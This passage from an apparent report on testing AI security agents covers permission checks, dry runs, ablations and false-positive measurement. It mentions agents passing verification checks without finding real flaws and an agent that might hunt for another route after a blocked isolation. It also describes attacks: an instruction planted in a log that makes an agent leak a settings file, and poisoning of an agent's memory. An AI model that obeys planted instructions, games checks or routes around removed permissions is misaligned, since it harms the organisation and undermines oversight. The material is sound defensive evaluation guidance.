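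To check that the agent can no longer isolate a laptop, the tester has to send the request under the agent's identity without going through the model, because asking in a chat window tests only whether the model declines. Semperis does this in a demonstration, signing in as an agent identity and querying Microsoft's directory. The tester should then repeat each attempt through the agent's tools. A tool server may use its own, more powerful account, so a request that fails when sent directly could succeed through the tool.

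The log matters because a system can return an error after making the change, or queue the request for later approval. For Defender, Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* directs administrators to the Action Center's History tab for completed remediation actions. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes a role, a blueprint or a tool server. Microsoft's triage agent, set up as documented, would fail the second row.

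### How a reporting agent still changes things

An agent that passes every row can still cause a laptop to be isolated just by raising an alert. Microsoft explains that an alert in Defender creates an incident, which can start an automated investigation, and the investigation can identify isolation as the remedy. Whether Defender then isolates the device or waits for approval depends on the automation level of its device group. At the full level, which Microsoft recommends, Defender isolates the device without waiting. Requiring approval for everything would prevent this but would also weaken protection the company already has. It's better to send the agent's findings to a separate queue that doesn't trigger any automation. If the company sorts devices into groups by tag, an agent that can edit tags could also change a laptop's automation level.

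Tickets and shared memory have slower effects. An engineer or a green agent that reads "this server needs isolating" in a ticket may isolate the server. Memory changes the agent being tested. Microsoft's triage agent can store analysts' corrections as lessons that affect its later verdicts on similar emails, and Microsoft acknowledges that a malicious or mistaken correction could poison this memory. The invented company should treat a new lesson like a new prompt, which under its plan invalidates earlier results. Analysts using Microsoft's agent can avoid the problem by saving a correction only for the audit record.

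Reading data also puts a load on systems. If the invented company's agent runs 20 queries for each of its 10,000 alerts, it makes 200,000 queries in 30 days, or about 6,700 a day. A log database built for searching will handle this, but an old payroll system may not, and some industrial controllers can crash during an ordinary network scan. The company can cap the number of queries and have the agent read copies of the logs.

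Finally, a read-only agent can read secrets and repeat them. Logs, scripts and mailboxes often contain passwords. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an instruction planted in a log file that makes an agent include the contents of a settings file in its report. Removing the agent's permission to change things doesn't prevent this, because the agent is supposed to write reports. The company has to keep such files out of the agent's reach and check reports for passwords and keys before sharing them more widely.

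### The record of a proposed action

Each proposed action needs a record complete enough for a reviewer to judge it weeks later. One from the invented company might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| **Evidence seen** | Saved copies of the alert and 14 log entries, with the query that found each |
| **Command and target** | The full isolation request, with the laptop's permanent device number |
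| **Time** | Alert at 09:41:03 and proposal at 09:42:16 on 9 March 2027 |
| **Confidence** | 0.85 that the attack is real |
| **Versions** | The exact model, prompt, tool list and stored lessons |

The record should hold a copy of the evidence, not links to it. If the company deletes logs after 30 days, the evidence for a proposal made on 1 March will be gone before the decision meeting on 13 April. The time of each proposal helps estimate B, the loss avoided by acting at once, because it shows how much sooner than the analysts the agent would have acted.

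*AgentSOC* (Roy and Singh, 2026), a design for an automated security operations centre, gives an example in which the system assigns a confidence score of 0.74 to stolen credentials and 0.21 to a harmless misconfiguration. These scores express how well the evidence supports each explanation, not how often such findings prove correct. The invented company can use a score of 0.85 as p in the break-even formula only if adjudication shows that about 85% of findings with that score are real. In the same example, the system ranks isolating the computer above disabling the user's account. Keeping lower-ranked alternatives helps reviewers when the agent has found a real attack but chosen the wrong response.

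The company needs records for all 10,000 alerts, including those the agent passed over, so that people can look for missed attacks. It should store these records where the agent can't edit them. A product's activity display may not be enough. For example, Security Copilot's map of an agent's steps shows each step's title, status, duration and time, but Microsoft says it doesn't explain in depth what the agent did in each step.

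### Recommendation, dry run or copy

In the simplest design, the agent recommends actions in words. This is the safest design because the agent needs no tools for acting, but a recommendation such as "isolate the finance laptop" leaves the reviewer to work out which laptop the agent meant. An agent that recognises attacks well but confuses computers with similar names would still get a perfect score.

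In a dry run, the agent builds the complete command, and the software records it instead of executing it. Reviewers can then check the target and settings as well as the diagnosis. Roy and Singh's design starts every execution in dry-run mode and moves to full execution when conditions allow. Their small demonstration tested the reasoning steps but not execution, so it provides no evidence about how well this works. If the same component can also execute commands, one wrong setting turns the dry run into a real one. Replacing the isolation tool with a recorder that has no credentials is safer.

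If the recorder returns success to the agent, everything the agent does next will be based on an isolation that never happened. If it returns failure, the agent may look for another way to cut off the laptop. Ending the run once the agent proposes the isolation avoids both problems, but shows nothing about the agent's later steps.

The agent can carry out the command on a copy, such as a cloned server on a separate network. Reviewers can then see whether the command works, whether rollback restores the server and what the agent does afterwards. The company must cut the copy off from real systems and replace its passwords and keys. Otherwise, an agent with full powers over the clone could reach systems connected to the original. No customers or employees use the copy, so it can't show how running the command on the real server would disrupt them.

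For the invented company, a dry run suits all 10,000 alerts, since cloning the affected systems for each one would be impractical. Cloning is worth the expense for a sample of the proposed server isolations, where each mistake would cost $20,000.

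## Testing whether one class of agent works without the others

The invented company is trialing a triage agent, which belongs to the blue class. Vendors sell blue agents in sets with red and green ones, but the company may want only the blue agent, perhaps because red agents cost extra or because its staff don't want a green agent near a production server. It then needs to test whether it can switch on the blue class alone, whether the blue agent judges alerts as well without the others, and whether switching off the green class removes the ability to make changes.

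A blue agent might run alone but judge badly because it no longer receives the red agents' findings. A green agent might disappear from the product's menu while its account keeps all its permissions.

### How Perception and Wiz join their agents

Microsoft made Perception generally available in November 2026. Spcnet.it's *Microsoft Perception è ora generalmente disponibile* (2026) lists eight agents and their status:

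| Class | Agent | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | Recon Agent | Maps weaknesses that an attacker could reach | Generally available |
| **Red** | Web App Pen Test Agent | Tests authorised web applications for exploitable flaws | Preview |
| **Blue** | Alert Triage Agent | Judges alerts and explains its verdicts | Generally available |
| **Blue** | Attack Investigation Agent | Reconstructs confirmed attacks and recommends responses | Generally available |
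| **Blue** | Threat Intelligence Agent | Turns outside reports about attackers into structured findings | Generally available |
| **Blue** | Detection Authoring Agent | Drafts rules that raise new alerts | Generally available |
| **Green** | Posture Prioritization Agent | Ranks weaknesses by importance | Generally available |
| **Green** | Risk Reduction Agent | Proposes firewall changes and coordinates patching | Preview |

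*Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists only the Recon Agent and four blue agents as generally available, so it is unclear whether the Posture Prioritization Agent is too. Customers can check in their own accounts. Because ranking weaknesses doesn't change anything on a server, the Posture Prioritization Agent needs less attention than the Risk Reduction Agent.

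The agents' separate release dates don't show that they work independently, and several parts of Microsoft's Perception tie them together. A playbook calls a series of agents to reach one security goal, which the user picks from a list or describes in a chat. *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (Montenegro, 2026) describes an orchestrator agent that routes the work and a message bus that passes context between agents. The agents also share a continually updated picture of the customer's devices, accounts and data. Microsoft says the three classes "hand off to each other automatically".

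Blue agents can at least start without red ones. According to Microsoft, customers can set triggers that run the triage and investigation agents' own playbooks, so these agents can begin before an analyst opens the alert. It is harder to tell how much they lose without red agents. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* describes demonstrations in which blue agents collect intelligence about attackers and pass it to red agents, which use it to search for ways in. Blue agents then investigate and rank what the red agents found, and green agents draft fixes. Switching off the red agents would remove both the recipient of the blue agents' intelligence and the source of the findings they investigate. But the demonstrations covered only web applications, and a blue agent judging a phishing email may hardly need a red agent.

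Wiz sells three security agents, called Red, Blue and Green. The Red Agent tests web applications and APIs. The Blue Agent starts investigating when a threat triggers it, and the Green Agent traces a weakness to its cause and writes instructions for fixing it. All three use the Wiz Security Graph, a map of the customer's systems and how they connect. Customers connect the agents with Workflows, a drag-and-drop tool for setting when agents run and which steps need a person's approval.

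In Wiz's worked example, the Red Agent finds that outsiders can bypass a chatbot's login and extract personal data. The Green Agent works out the fix and finds the developer responsible. The Blue Agent investigates suspicious activity on the system hosting the chatbot in parallel, and nothing in the example requires it to wait for the Red Agent. It may benefit from the Red Agent's findings if they reach the shared graph.

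Neither Microsoft's product page nor Wiz's announcement says how well the blue agents perform alone, what happens to a hand-off when the receiving agent is off, or how long a disabled agent's findings stay in the shared context. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* says customers will have to find out how narrowly they can restrict each Perception agent's permissions. UNU asked in August whether organisations could enforce separation of duties, which would stop one agent from both proposing a change and carrying it out.

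### Whether switching off a green agent removes its powers

Wiz's Green Agent produces a verdict and instructions, while a Workflow starts the change. A customer can set a Workflow to block public access to a storage folder when the Green Agent's confidence in the fix is high, and to ask a developer for approval when it is lower. Disabling the Green Agent removes this Workflow's trigger but leaves the blocking step in place, and somebody could later attach that step to a Blue Agent verdict. A company that wants no automated remediation therefore has to remove the remediation steps from its Workflows and withdraw the credentials they use. In its announcement, Wiz doesn't say whether customers can disable the Green Agent alone.

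Perception also separates deciding from acting. According to Spcnet.it, "actuators" in a layer beneath the agents isolate devices or revoke access. The Attack Investigation Agent is blue, yet it recommends isolating devices and containing accounts. Turning off every green agent would still leave an agent that proposes isolation and a component that can carry it out. Microsoft says the product asks for approval before critical actions, but that would be approval mode, not detection-only mode.

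*Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) describes new controls that assess each agent's risk and can block it from making changes, require a person to intervene or shut it down. These controls would help if a green agent started to misbehave, but a detection-only trial needs the agent's powers removed from the start. Security Copilot, a separate Microsoft product, lets customers run or pause each agent individually, according to Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*. Pausing an agent stops its work but may not withdraw its permissions.

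The agent's accounts need the most careful check. Montenegro writes that Perception handles identity through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing AI agents. In Agent 365, an agent can have both an identity and a linked user account with a mailbox. Rencore, which sells governance software, warns in *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365* that an administrator may disable the user account but leave the identity enabled. The agent then looks switched off but can still obtain access tokens and act.

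Rencore's *Automations for Microsoft Agent 365* describes a stronger measure, a "kill switch" that disables the account of the blueprint behind an agent's identity. If a blue and a green agent share a blueprint, it could stop both. Deleting the blueprint is worse, because it also deletes every identity created from it. Rencore's *Automation actions for Microsoft Agent 365* advises disabling the blueprint first if anyone might still be using it. An administrator should therefore list the identities under a blueprint before disabling or deleting it.

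So the vendors' descriptions don't establish that a customer can fully disable a green agent in either product. The refusal test can show whether the agent is fully disabled in one installation, if the tester repeats it with the green agent's credentials and with those of every component that acts on its behalf. In Perception, the tester can also check the usage dashboard, which breaks down spending by agent, to see whether a supposedly disabled agent is still running and adding costs.

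### Mapping what each class needs

Before disabling anything, the company should list every input, output, shared memory and credential of each class of agent. Microsoft's documentation of its Security Copilot agents is a useful model because it lists what triggers each agent, what the agent may read, which identity it uses and which plugins, or data connections, it needs. The Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent, for example, requires one plugin. Two optional plugins add context about the customer's internet-facing systems and known software flaws to its report.

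A missing optional input can cause more trouble in a test than a missing required one. The agent will probably fail visibly without a required plugin, but it still produces a report when an optional one is missing, and that report may be worded as confidently as before.

If the invented company tried one agent of each class, its map might look like this:

| | Red agent | Blue agent | Green agent |
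|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Server list; intelligence from the blue agent | Alerts and logs; red findings (optional) | Confirmed attacks from the blue agent; weaknesses from the red agent |
| **Outputs** | Weaknesses, with proof | Verdicts and proposed isolations | Proposed fixes |
| **Shared memory** | Writes weaknesses to the system map | Reads the map and adds verdicts | Reads weaknesses and verdicts |
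| **Credentials** | Test accounts on authorised applications | Read-only account | Read-only account; no access to the automation platform |

The first version of such a map is usually wrong, since it records what people think the agents exchange. To correct it, the company can run all three agents in detection-only mode for a few days and add any connections that appear in their activity logs but not on the map. Forrester recommends requiring detailed activity data by default, since one agent's failure can spread to the others.

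### Choosing the combinations

Each of the three agent classes can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. Three of those combinations deserve a full test at the invented company.

The first test runs the blue agent alone, since the company may end up buying only that. It also provides the baseline for judging what the other classes add. The second test adds the red agent to see whether its findings improve the blue agent's verdicts enough to justify the cost. The third test runs all three, with the green agent only proposing fixes. Reviewers can see whether those fixes suit the attacks the blue agent confirmed, and whether the green agent's own investigation exposes any of the blue agent's mistakes.

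The remaining five combinations are less useful here. With every agent off, the analysts work as they do today, and the company can take that baseline from its existing records. A red agent alone tests for weaknesses but judges no alerts. A green agent alone has no confirmed attacks to work on. Red and green together could make sense for a team that only wants to repair weaknesses, but this company wants to judge alerts. Blue and green would be more useful if the company had already decided never to buy a red agent, because a test should cover any combination the company might run.

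Red agents need extra care because some of them can't be read-only. An agent that proves a flaw by exploiting it attacks a real application and could change its data. The company should run such an agent against a test copy or against applications whose owners have agreed to the test.

### Replaying old cases, then running live

The company can now disable one class of agent, confirm that its powers are gone, and replay the same cases with and without it. Perception's Detection Authoring Agent tests new detection rules in a similar way, running them on the customer's past logs to estimate how many alerts they would raise.

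Replaying a case for an agent takes more preparation than replaying it for a rule, because an agent searches for evidence. If it can open a ticket written two days after the alert, it may read that the alert turned out to be ransomware. Each replay should therefore give the agent only the data that existed at the time of the alert. The model, instructions and tools have to stay the same between runs, and the company must reset the shared memory so that agents in the second run can't read verdicts from the first.

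Old findings in shared memory can also hide the blue agent's dependence on the red agent. If the company switches off the red agent but leaves last week's findings in the system map, the blue agent will do well the next day because it is still using the red agent's work. Months later, the map will list servers that no longer exist and omit new ones, and the blue agent's verdicts may get worse even though nobody has changed the agent. The replay without red findings should therefore start from a map that never contained them. Another run with three-month-old findings would show how much outdated findings harm the verdicts.

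The next step is a live run, because replaying isolated cases can miss problems with timing and routing. In detection-only mode, neither version of the blue agent can change anything, so both can judge the same live alert and be compared directly, provided each has its own memory. Running both roughly doubles the cost, which matters with a product like Perception that charges by consumption.

Some failures produce no visible error. A blue agent may wait indefinitely for a red agent's reply. If the analysts leave these stalled alerts out of the count, the agent's accuracy will look better than it is, so an alert without a verdict by the deadline should count as an error. The blue agent may also confirm an attack and hand it to the disabled green agent, whose queue nobody reads. The company can check for this by seeding an attack and tracking whether the finding reaches a person.

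An orchestrator can also create the opposite problem by reassigning the missing agent's work. With the green agent off, the orchestrator might send the blue agent a request to isolate a laptop, which could succeed if the two agents share an account. Forrester recommends separate permissions for each agent, which would make the request fail. The blue agent's log should then show the attempt, and the company should find out why the orchestrator made it.

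Turning off one class of agent can also remove checks that nobody designed. Suppose the blue agent often mistakes a backup program for data theft, and the green agent, while looking for something to fix, finds the backup schedule and drops the case. Analysts never see the mistake while both agents are on. With the green agent off, every such case reaches them, although the blue agent is no worse than before.

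The red agent's test attacks trigger alerts, so the red agent affects the set of alerts as well as the verdicts. If the blue agent can look up which attacks the red agent launched, it gets easy cases that disappear when the red agent is off. The company should label the alerts from test attacks and leave them out of both counts.

### A paired test on 1,000 cases

In February, before its trial starts, the invented company replays 1,000 older cases that its analysts have already adjudicated. These are separate from the 10,000 alerts of the trial. The blue agent judges every case twice, once with the red agent's findings and once without them:

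| | Right without red findings | Wrong without red findings |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with red findings** | 930 | 34 |
| **Wrong with red findings** | 12 | 24 |

With red findings, the agent is right in 930 + 34 = 964 cases, or 96.4%. Without them, it is right in 930 + 12 = 942, or 94.2%. The company wants to know whether chance could easily explain the gap of 2.2 percentage points.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, answers this by looking only at the cases where the two results differ. The 930 cases that the agent got right both ways and the 24 that it got wrong both ways reveal nothing about which version is better. That leaves 46 cases. If the red findings made no difference to accuracy, each of those 46 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss, and the company would expect about 23 on each. It got 34 and 12. The usual formula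 squares the difference and divides it by the total:

(34 − 12)² / (34 + 12) = 484 / 46 ≈ 10.5.

This figure would exceed 3.84 by chance alone about one time in 20. An exact calculation shows that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 34 to 12 about once in 600 tries. The red findings therefore probably help on cases like these. The size of the benefit is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points.

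The test assumes the cases are independent. If 20 of the 34 came from one phishing campaign, the agent may have recognized one useful pattern 20 times, which is much weaker evidence than 20 separate successes. The company should group related cases before counting them. It should also choose its main comparison in advance, because the more combinations it compares, the more likely one is to look better by luck.

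The blue agent's output varies randomly from run to run, so red findings may not have misled it in the 12 cases it got right only without them. Suppose the company runs the blue agent twice without red findings, and 13 cases are right only the first time and 11 only the second. Ordinary variation could then account for most of the 12. A repeat run takes little effort and can keep the company from adopting a wrong theory about what the red agent is doing.

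Accuracy also gives the same weight to a false alarm and a missed attack. Suppose all 34 cases were harmless alerts and all 12 were real attacks on laptops. At the company's assumed costs, adding the red findings would save 34 × $200 = $6,800 by preventing wrong isolations, but lose at least 12 × $5,000 = $60,000 by missing attacks. The more accurate version would then be the worse one to buy. The company therefore needs to divide the 46 cases into real attacks and harmless alerts before it chooses a version.

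### Why a result belongs to one combination

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of experiment an ablation. They remove one component, keep everything else the same and measure the change. The headline figures for commercial security agents measure other things. Spcnet.it reports that Microsoft's Web App Pen Test Agent completed an average of 31.0% of tasks on a benchmark called Incalmo, against 15.2% for OpenAI's Codex. The two products may differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show what either would lose without one of its parts. Montenegro cites Microsoft's claim that one Perception workflow compresses about 146 hours of specialist work, and Wiz says some of its customers have cut the time to resolve problems from hours to minutes. Both claims are about agents working together, and neither shows how much of the gain would remain with the blue agent alone.

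Even a published ablation would be only a rough guide for the invented company, because its alerts, logs and servers differ from any laboratory's. The company's own replay is more relevant, but the 96.4% applies only to a blue agent that receives fresh red findings. If the company cancels the red agent in June to save money, then based on the replay, errors would rise from 36 to 58 per 1,000 similar cases, an increase of about 60%, even though the blue agent's settings page would look the same as it did in March.

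The company also needs to test all three classes together, because it cannot find their combined effect by adding up their separate effects. Suppose red findings raise the blue agent's accuracy by two points, and a green agent's checks also raise it by two points when no red agent is running. Using all three might raise accuracy by four points, or by only two if the red and green agents help with the same cases. The gain could be even smaller if the red and green agents contradict each other.

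Under the company's trial plan, switching another class of agent on or off should therefore invalidate earlier results, just as a new model would, even if the blue agent is unchanged.

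## Measuring the false-positive rate

On 1 March the invented company's agent starts judging alerts. To measure how often it is wrong, the company has to decide what counts as one case. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) covers 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre. In November 2021 an attacker got into one of the centre's servers through a misconfigured database and from there tried to log in to other machines, which produced 1,069 alerts of one type. If each alert counted as a case, an agent that flagged them all would be credited with 1,069 correct findings for detecting one attack, and hundreds of mistakes elsewhere would look minor by comparison.

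The company could count alerts, incidents (all the alerts with one cause) or proposed actions. Alerts measure the analysts' workload, and incidents show how many separate attacks the agent noticed. Proposed actions are the better unit for deciding on promotion, because a wrong isolation does the same harm however many alerts led to it. The company therefore merges repeated reports of one cause on one computer, so that twenty alerts about a laptop's backup program become one alert with at most one proposed isolation. The 10,000 alerts are those left after merging. The merging rule belongs in the trial plan, since anyone who writes it after seeing the results could lower the measured false-positive rate by merging only the mistakes.

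The company also has to define "harmless". For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres. The interviewees attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", where the alarm correctly matches its rule but the behaviour has a legitimate explanation. Yang and colleagues classified 49% of their alerts as benign triggers. Even though the rule worked in these cases, the agent's job is to work out whether a match matters, so flagging a benign trigger as an attack is a false positive.

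Failed attacks, which make up at least 27% of the alerts in the same data, are harder to classify. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built a read-only agent for a university's security team and compared its draft reports with the analysts' final reports on 108 tickets. The agent labeled seven tickets malicious that the analysts labeled benign. Four of the seven involved incoming traffic that the firewall had already dropped. It was reasonable to call that traffic an attack, but also reasonable to close the ticket. The invented company decides in advance that a proposal to isolate a computer counts as a false positive if the firewall stopped the attempt and nothing reached that computer.

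### A 2% false-positive rate and four wrong actions in five

By 30 March the agent has judged all 10,000 alerts, of which 50 were real attacks:

| | Agent flags | Agent doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Harmless** | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| **Total** | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is 199 / 9,950, or 2.0%. Precision is 45 / 244, or 18.4%. Each flagged alert comes with a proposed isolation, so if the agent had been able to act, about four in five of its isolations would have cut off a healthy computer.

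Both figures are correct. The agent rarely errs on any one harmless alert, but harmless alerts outnumber attacks by 199 to 1. The general relation, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

Here recall is 45 / 50, or 90%, and the base rate is 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%. The numerator is 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045. The denominator is that plus the false positives, 0.02 × 0.995 = 0.0199, which makes 0.0244. Dividing 0.0045 by 0.0244 gives 18.4% again.

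The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's error rates while ignoring how rare attacks are. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied it to computer security, using the example of a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Only one record in 50,000 then belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all the intrusion records would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that same rate, a detector that caught only 70% of them would still have a precision of 58%, so the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. The same is true for the invented company, where catching all 50 attacks would raise the agent's precision from 18.4% to 20.1%, while halving the false positives would raise it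 to about 31%.

More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) complained that the field still had no clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate was. No single number would do, because the answer depends on the base rate. For example, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested agents on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. That is a reasonable design for comparing agents, but its base rate is 36 times that of the invented company. An agent with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would have very different precision in different places:

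| Base rate | Where it applies | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Alerts tied to successful attacks in the data of Yang and colleagues | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | The invented company | 18.4% |
| 18% | The test set of Tsegai and colleagues | 91% |
| 50% | A demonstration with as many attacks as harmless cases | 98% |

A buyer should therefore ask for the base rate behind any precision figure. The false-positive rate carries over to other settings somewhat better, but adding easy cases to the test lowers it. If the company also fed the agent 10,000 routine login notices that it never flagged, the same 199 mistakes would give a rate of 1.0%. Overall accuracy is an even worse measure, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% of the alerts correctly, compared with 98.0% for the agent.

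The trial plan sets separate pass marks for laptops and servers, so precision has to be calculated separately for each. Suppose 204 of the 244 proposals concern laptops, of which 36 are correct, and the other 40 concern servers, of which 9 are correct. Precision is then 17.6% for laptops, well above their pass mark of 3.8%, and 22.5% for servers, far below their pass mark of 80%. With the same nine real attacks, the agent could have passed on servers with at most two false positives, but it had 31.

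A correct finding can still come with the wrong action, so reviewers give each proposal a second score for its action. The agent might recognise that someone has stolen an employee's password but propose isolating the employee's laptop, which leaves the thief free to log in from elsewhere. If 6 of the 45 correct findings had this fault, only 39 of the 244 isolations, or 16.0%, would have been right. TechRepublic suggests that pilots track the percentage of recommendations that need correction, which would catch such cases if reviewers also record what was wrong. In the university study, analysts kept at least some of the agent's text on 91% of tickets, but its recommended action on only 69%. Where they struck out the action, they usually kept the investigation. Twice they struck it out because of timing rather than a wrong diagnosis, as somebody had already disabled the user or the traffic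 had already been dropped.

### Deciding which cases were real

Comparing the agent's verdicts with its analysts' verdicts is easy, but it measures only how often they agree, not which flagged alerts were attacks. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six real cases from their own systems. The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72 (83%), and could also explain it correctly only 22 times. A perfect agent would therefore have agreed with them 83% of the time, less than the 100% scored by an agent that copied their mistakes. The analysts had only half an hour for all six cases, so reviewers with more time should do better.

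Agreement between the analysts and the agent is even weaker evidence of accuracy when the analysts have read the agent's report. Banstola and colleagues warn that their analysts weren't independent judges of accuracy, because the agent's reasoning influenced them. The researchers considered only one of the seven outright conflicts a clear error by the agent and the other six judgment calls.

Moosmann and colleagues used the centre's incident records and equipment database to determine what had happened in each case. One set of alarms about suspicious scanning came from a machine that the database listed as a vulnerability scanner, running on schedule. The invented company's reviewers can also check the calendar of planned changes, ask the person who was using the laptop, and look at what happened on it afterwards. They will sometimes know things that the agent couldn't have known at the time.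 It is fair to use that knowledge, because a wrong isolation would harm the company even if the agent's reasoning had been sensible.

Reviewers shouldn't see the agent's verdict until they have recorded their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their results overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing bad advice, and the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. Pathology differs from alert triage, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same over-reliance on automated output in aviation and monitoring work. The form that would affect this trial is "diagnostic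 review bias", which, according to Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, occurs when people who know that a test was positive search harder for signs of disease.

To hide the agent's verdict from reviewers, the plan mixes alerts that the agent passed over with those it flagged. If reviewers received only flagged alerts, they would know the verdict on each one. The saved evidence can also reveal the verdict, because the agent chose which log entries to save. Reviewers should start from the original alert, run their own searches and open the agent's evidence only after deciding.

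Two reviewers judge every proposed isolation in the invented company's trial. With thousands of proposals, one person could judge them all and a second could judge a random sample. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), one expert marked the events that mattered in each sequence of alerts, and a second independently repeated 11% of the work. Their answers were identical in about 40% of that sample and very different in about 20%. Marking events is harder than choosing between "real" and "harmless", but the result is still a reason not to treat one expert's labels as the truth.

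A high rate of agreement between reviewers can be mostly due to chance. Suppose the company mixes the 244 flagged alerts with 256 others, and each reviewer labels about 10% of the 500 alerts real. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the reviewers agree on 91% of alerts, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and the company should revisit its definition of "harmless" before it continues.

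A red agent's findings are often easier to judge because somebody can test them. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk about the security company XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt described planting a random string where no attacker should be able to read it. An agent that returns the string has found a real flaw. For other flaws, the agent supplies evidence, such as a web request, and ordinary code replays it. The checks needed repairs because agents found ways to pass some of them without finding a flaw. The checks also can't recognise intended behaviour. For example, some home storage devices intentionally let their users read any file, so an agent that reports this access as a flaw has described it accurately but hasn't found anything useful.

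### Cases that nobody can settle

Some alerts stay undecided because a log has expired or someone has wiped the laptop. Others need more time than the trial allows. At the supercomputing centre, investigations after a successful attack took 53 days on average, but the invented company's decision meeting comes two weeks after the last alert. The definition can also fail to settle a case. Moosmann and colleagues list one of their six cases as a false positive, but call it a true alarm in a footnote because the computer involved should never have produced that traffic.

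Reviewers therefore need a third verdict, "undecided", and the company has to report how many cases received it. Suppose 30 of the 199 false positives are really undecided cases, which the trial plan counts as harmless. The 244 proposals then consist of 45 real attacks, 169 harmless cases and 30 unknowns:

| Treatment of the 30 undecided cases | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | 45 / 244 | 18.4% |
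| Leave them out | 45 / 214 | 21.0% |
| Count them as real | 75 / 244 | 30.7% |

The true figure lies between those in the top and bottom rows. If both are on the same side of the pass mark, as they would be here for either mark, the undecided cases don't affect the decision. If the mark falls between them, the company needs more evidence or a longer trial. Leaving out the undecided cases assumes that they resemble the ones the reviewers could settle, which hard cases seldom do. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) found that most medical studies exclude such results or handle them with simple methods, which biases their accuracy figures.

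The agent may be undecided too. The university's agent marked 40 of its 108 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting an inconclusive test as a false positive if the patient is healthy and a false negative if the patient is ill. The false-positive part of that rule seems too harsh for a security agent. An uncertain verdict without a proposed action isolates nobody, so it shouldn't lower the precision of isolations. It does take up an analyst's time, so the company should count it separately.

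### How far to trust 18.4%

Another 30 days with the same agent would bring different alerts and a somewhat different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual way to estimate this uncertainty in tests of language models. The standard error of a proportion p from n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For 45 out of 244, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 14% to 23%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 14% to 24%. The false-positive rate is based on many more cases, so its interval is narrow, at 1.7% to 2.3%.

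*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the simple formula with fewer than a few hundred cases, and there are only 40 server proposals. For 9 right out of 40, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 12% to 38%, which is wide but far below 80%. For laptops the interval is 13% to 23%, all of it above 3.8%. The trial plan's phrase "after allowing for sampling error" means that the lower end of the interval has to exceed the mark.

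The simple formula fails when an agent makes no mistakes. If all 40 server isolations had been right, p would be 1 and the standard error would be zero, so the interval would have no width, even though 40 cases can't prove that the agent never errs. A better approach is to find the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no mistakes. If the agent errs at rate e, its chance of getting n independent cases all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives roughly 3/n. Forty cases without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%.

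To show that the error rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 cases without a mistake. That would take seven and a half months at 40 server proposals a month, and one mistake would raise the requirement to about 470 cases. Laptop isolations can't count toward the total because they aren't evidence of how well the agent judges servers, so each kind of action needs its own 300 cases. An 80% accuracy threshold requires far fewer. Fourteen correct server isolations in a row would support it, since an agent that was right exactly 80% of the time would manage that in fewer than one trial in 20. The company should calculate the number of cases it needs before the trial, when it can still choose a longer period or a narrower claim.

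### Related alerts and an unrepresentative month

Like the paired test, these formulas assume that the cases are independent. Merging repeated reports about one laptop doesn't guarantee independence, because one faulty software update can set off alerts on 50 laptops, and the agent will probably judge them all the same way. In the test set of Tsegai and colleagues, one rule about web-server errors produced 187 of the 225 attack alerts and a closely related rule produced another 33, so an agent that recognized that one pattern would catch nearly all of these alerts. At the university, 15 of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign came from one signature, which fires on a tunnelling service that students commonly use.

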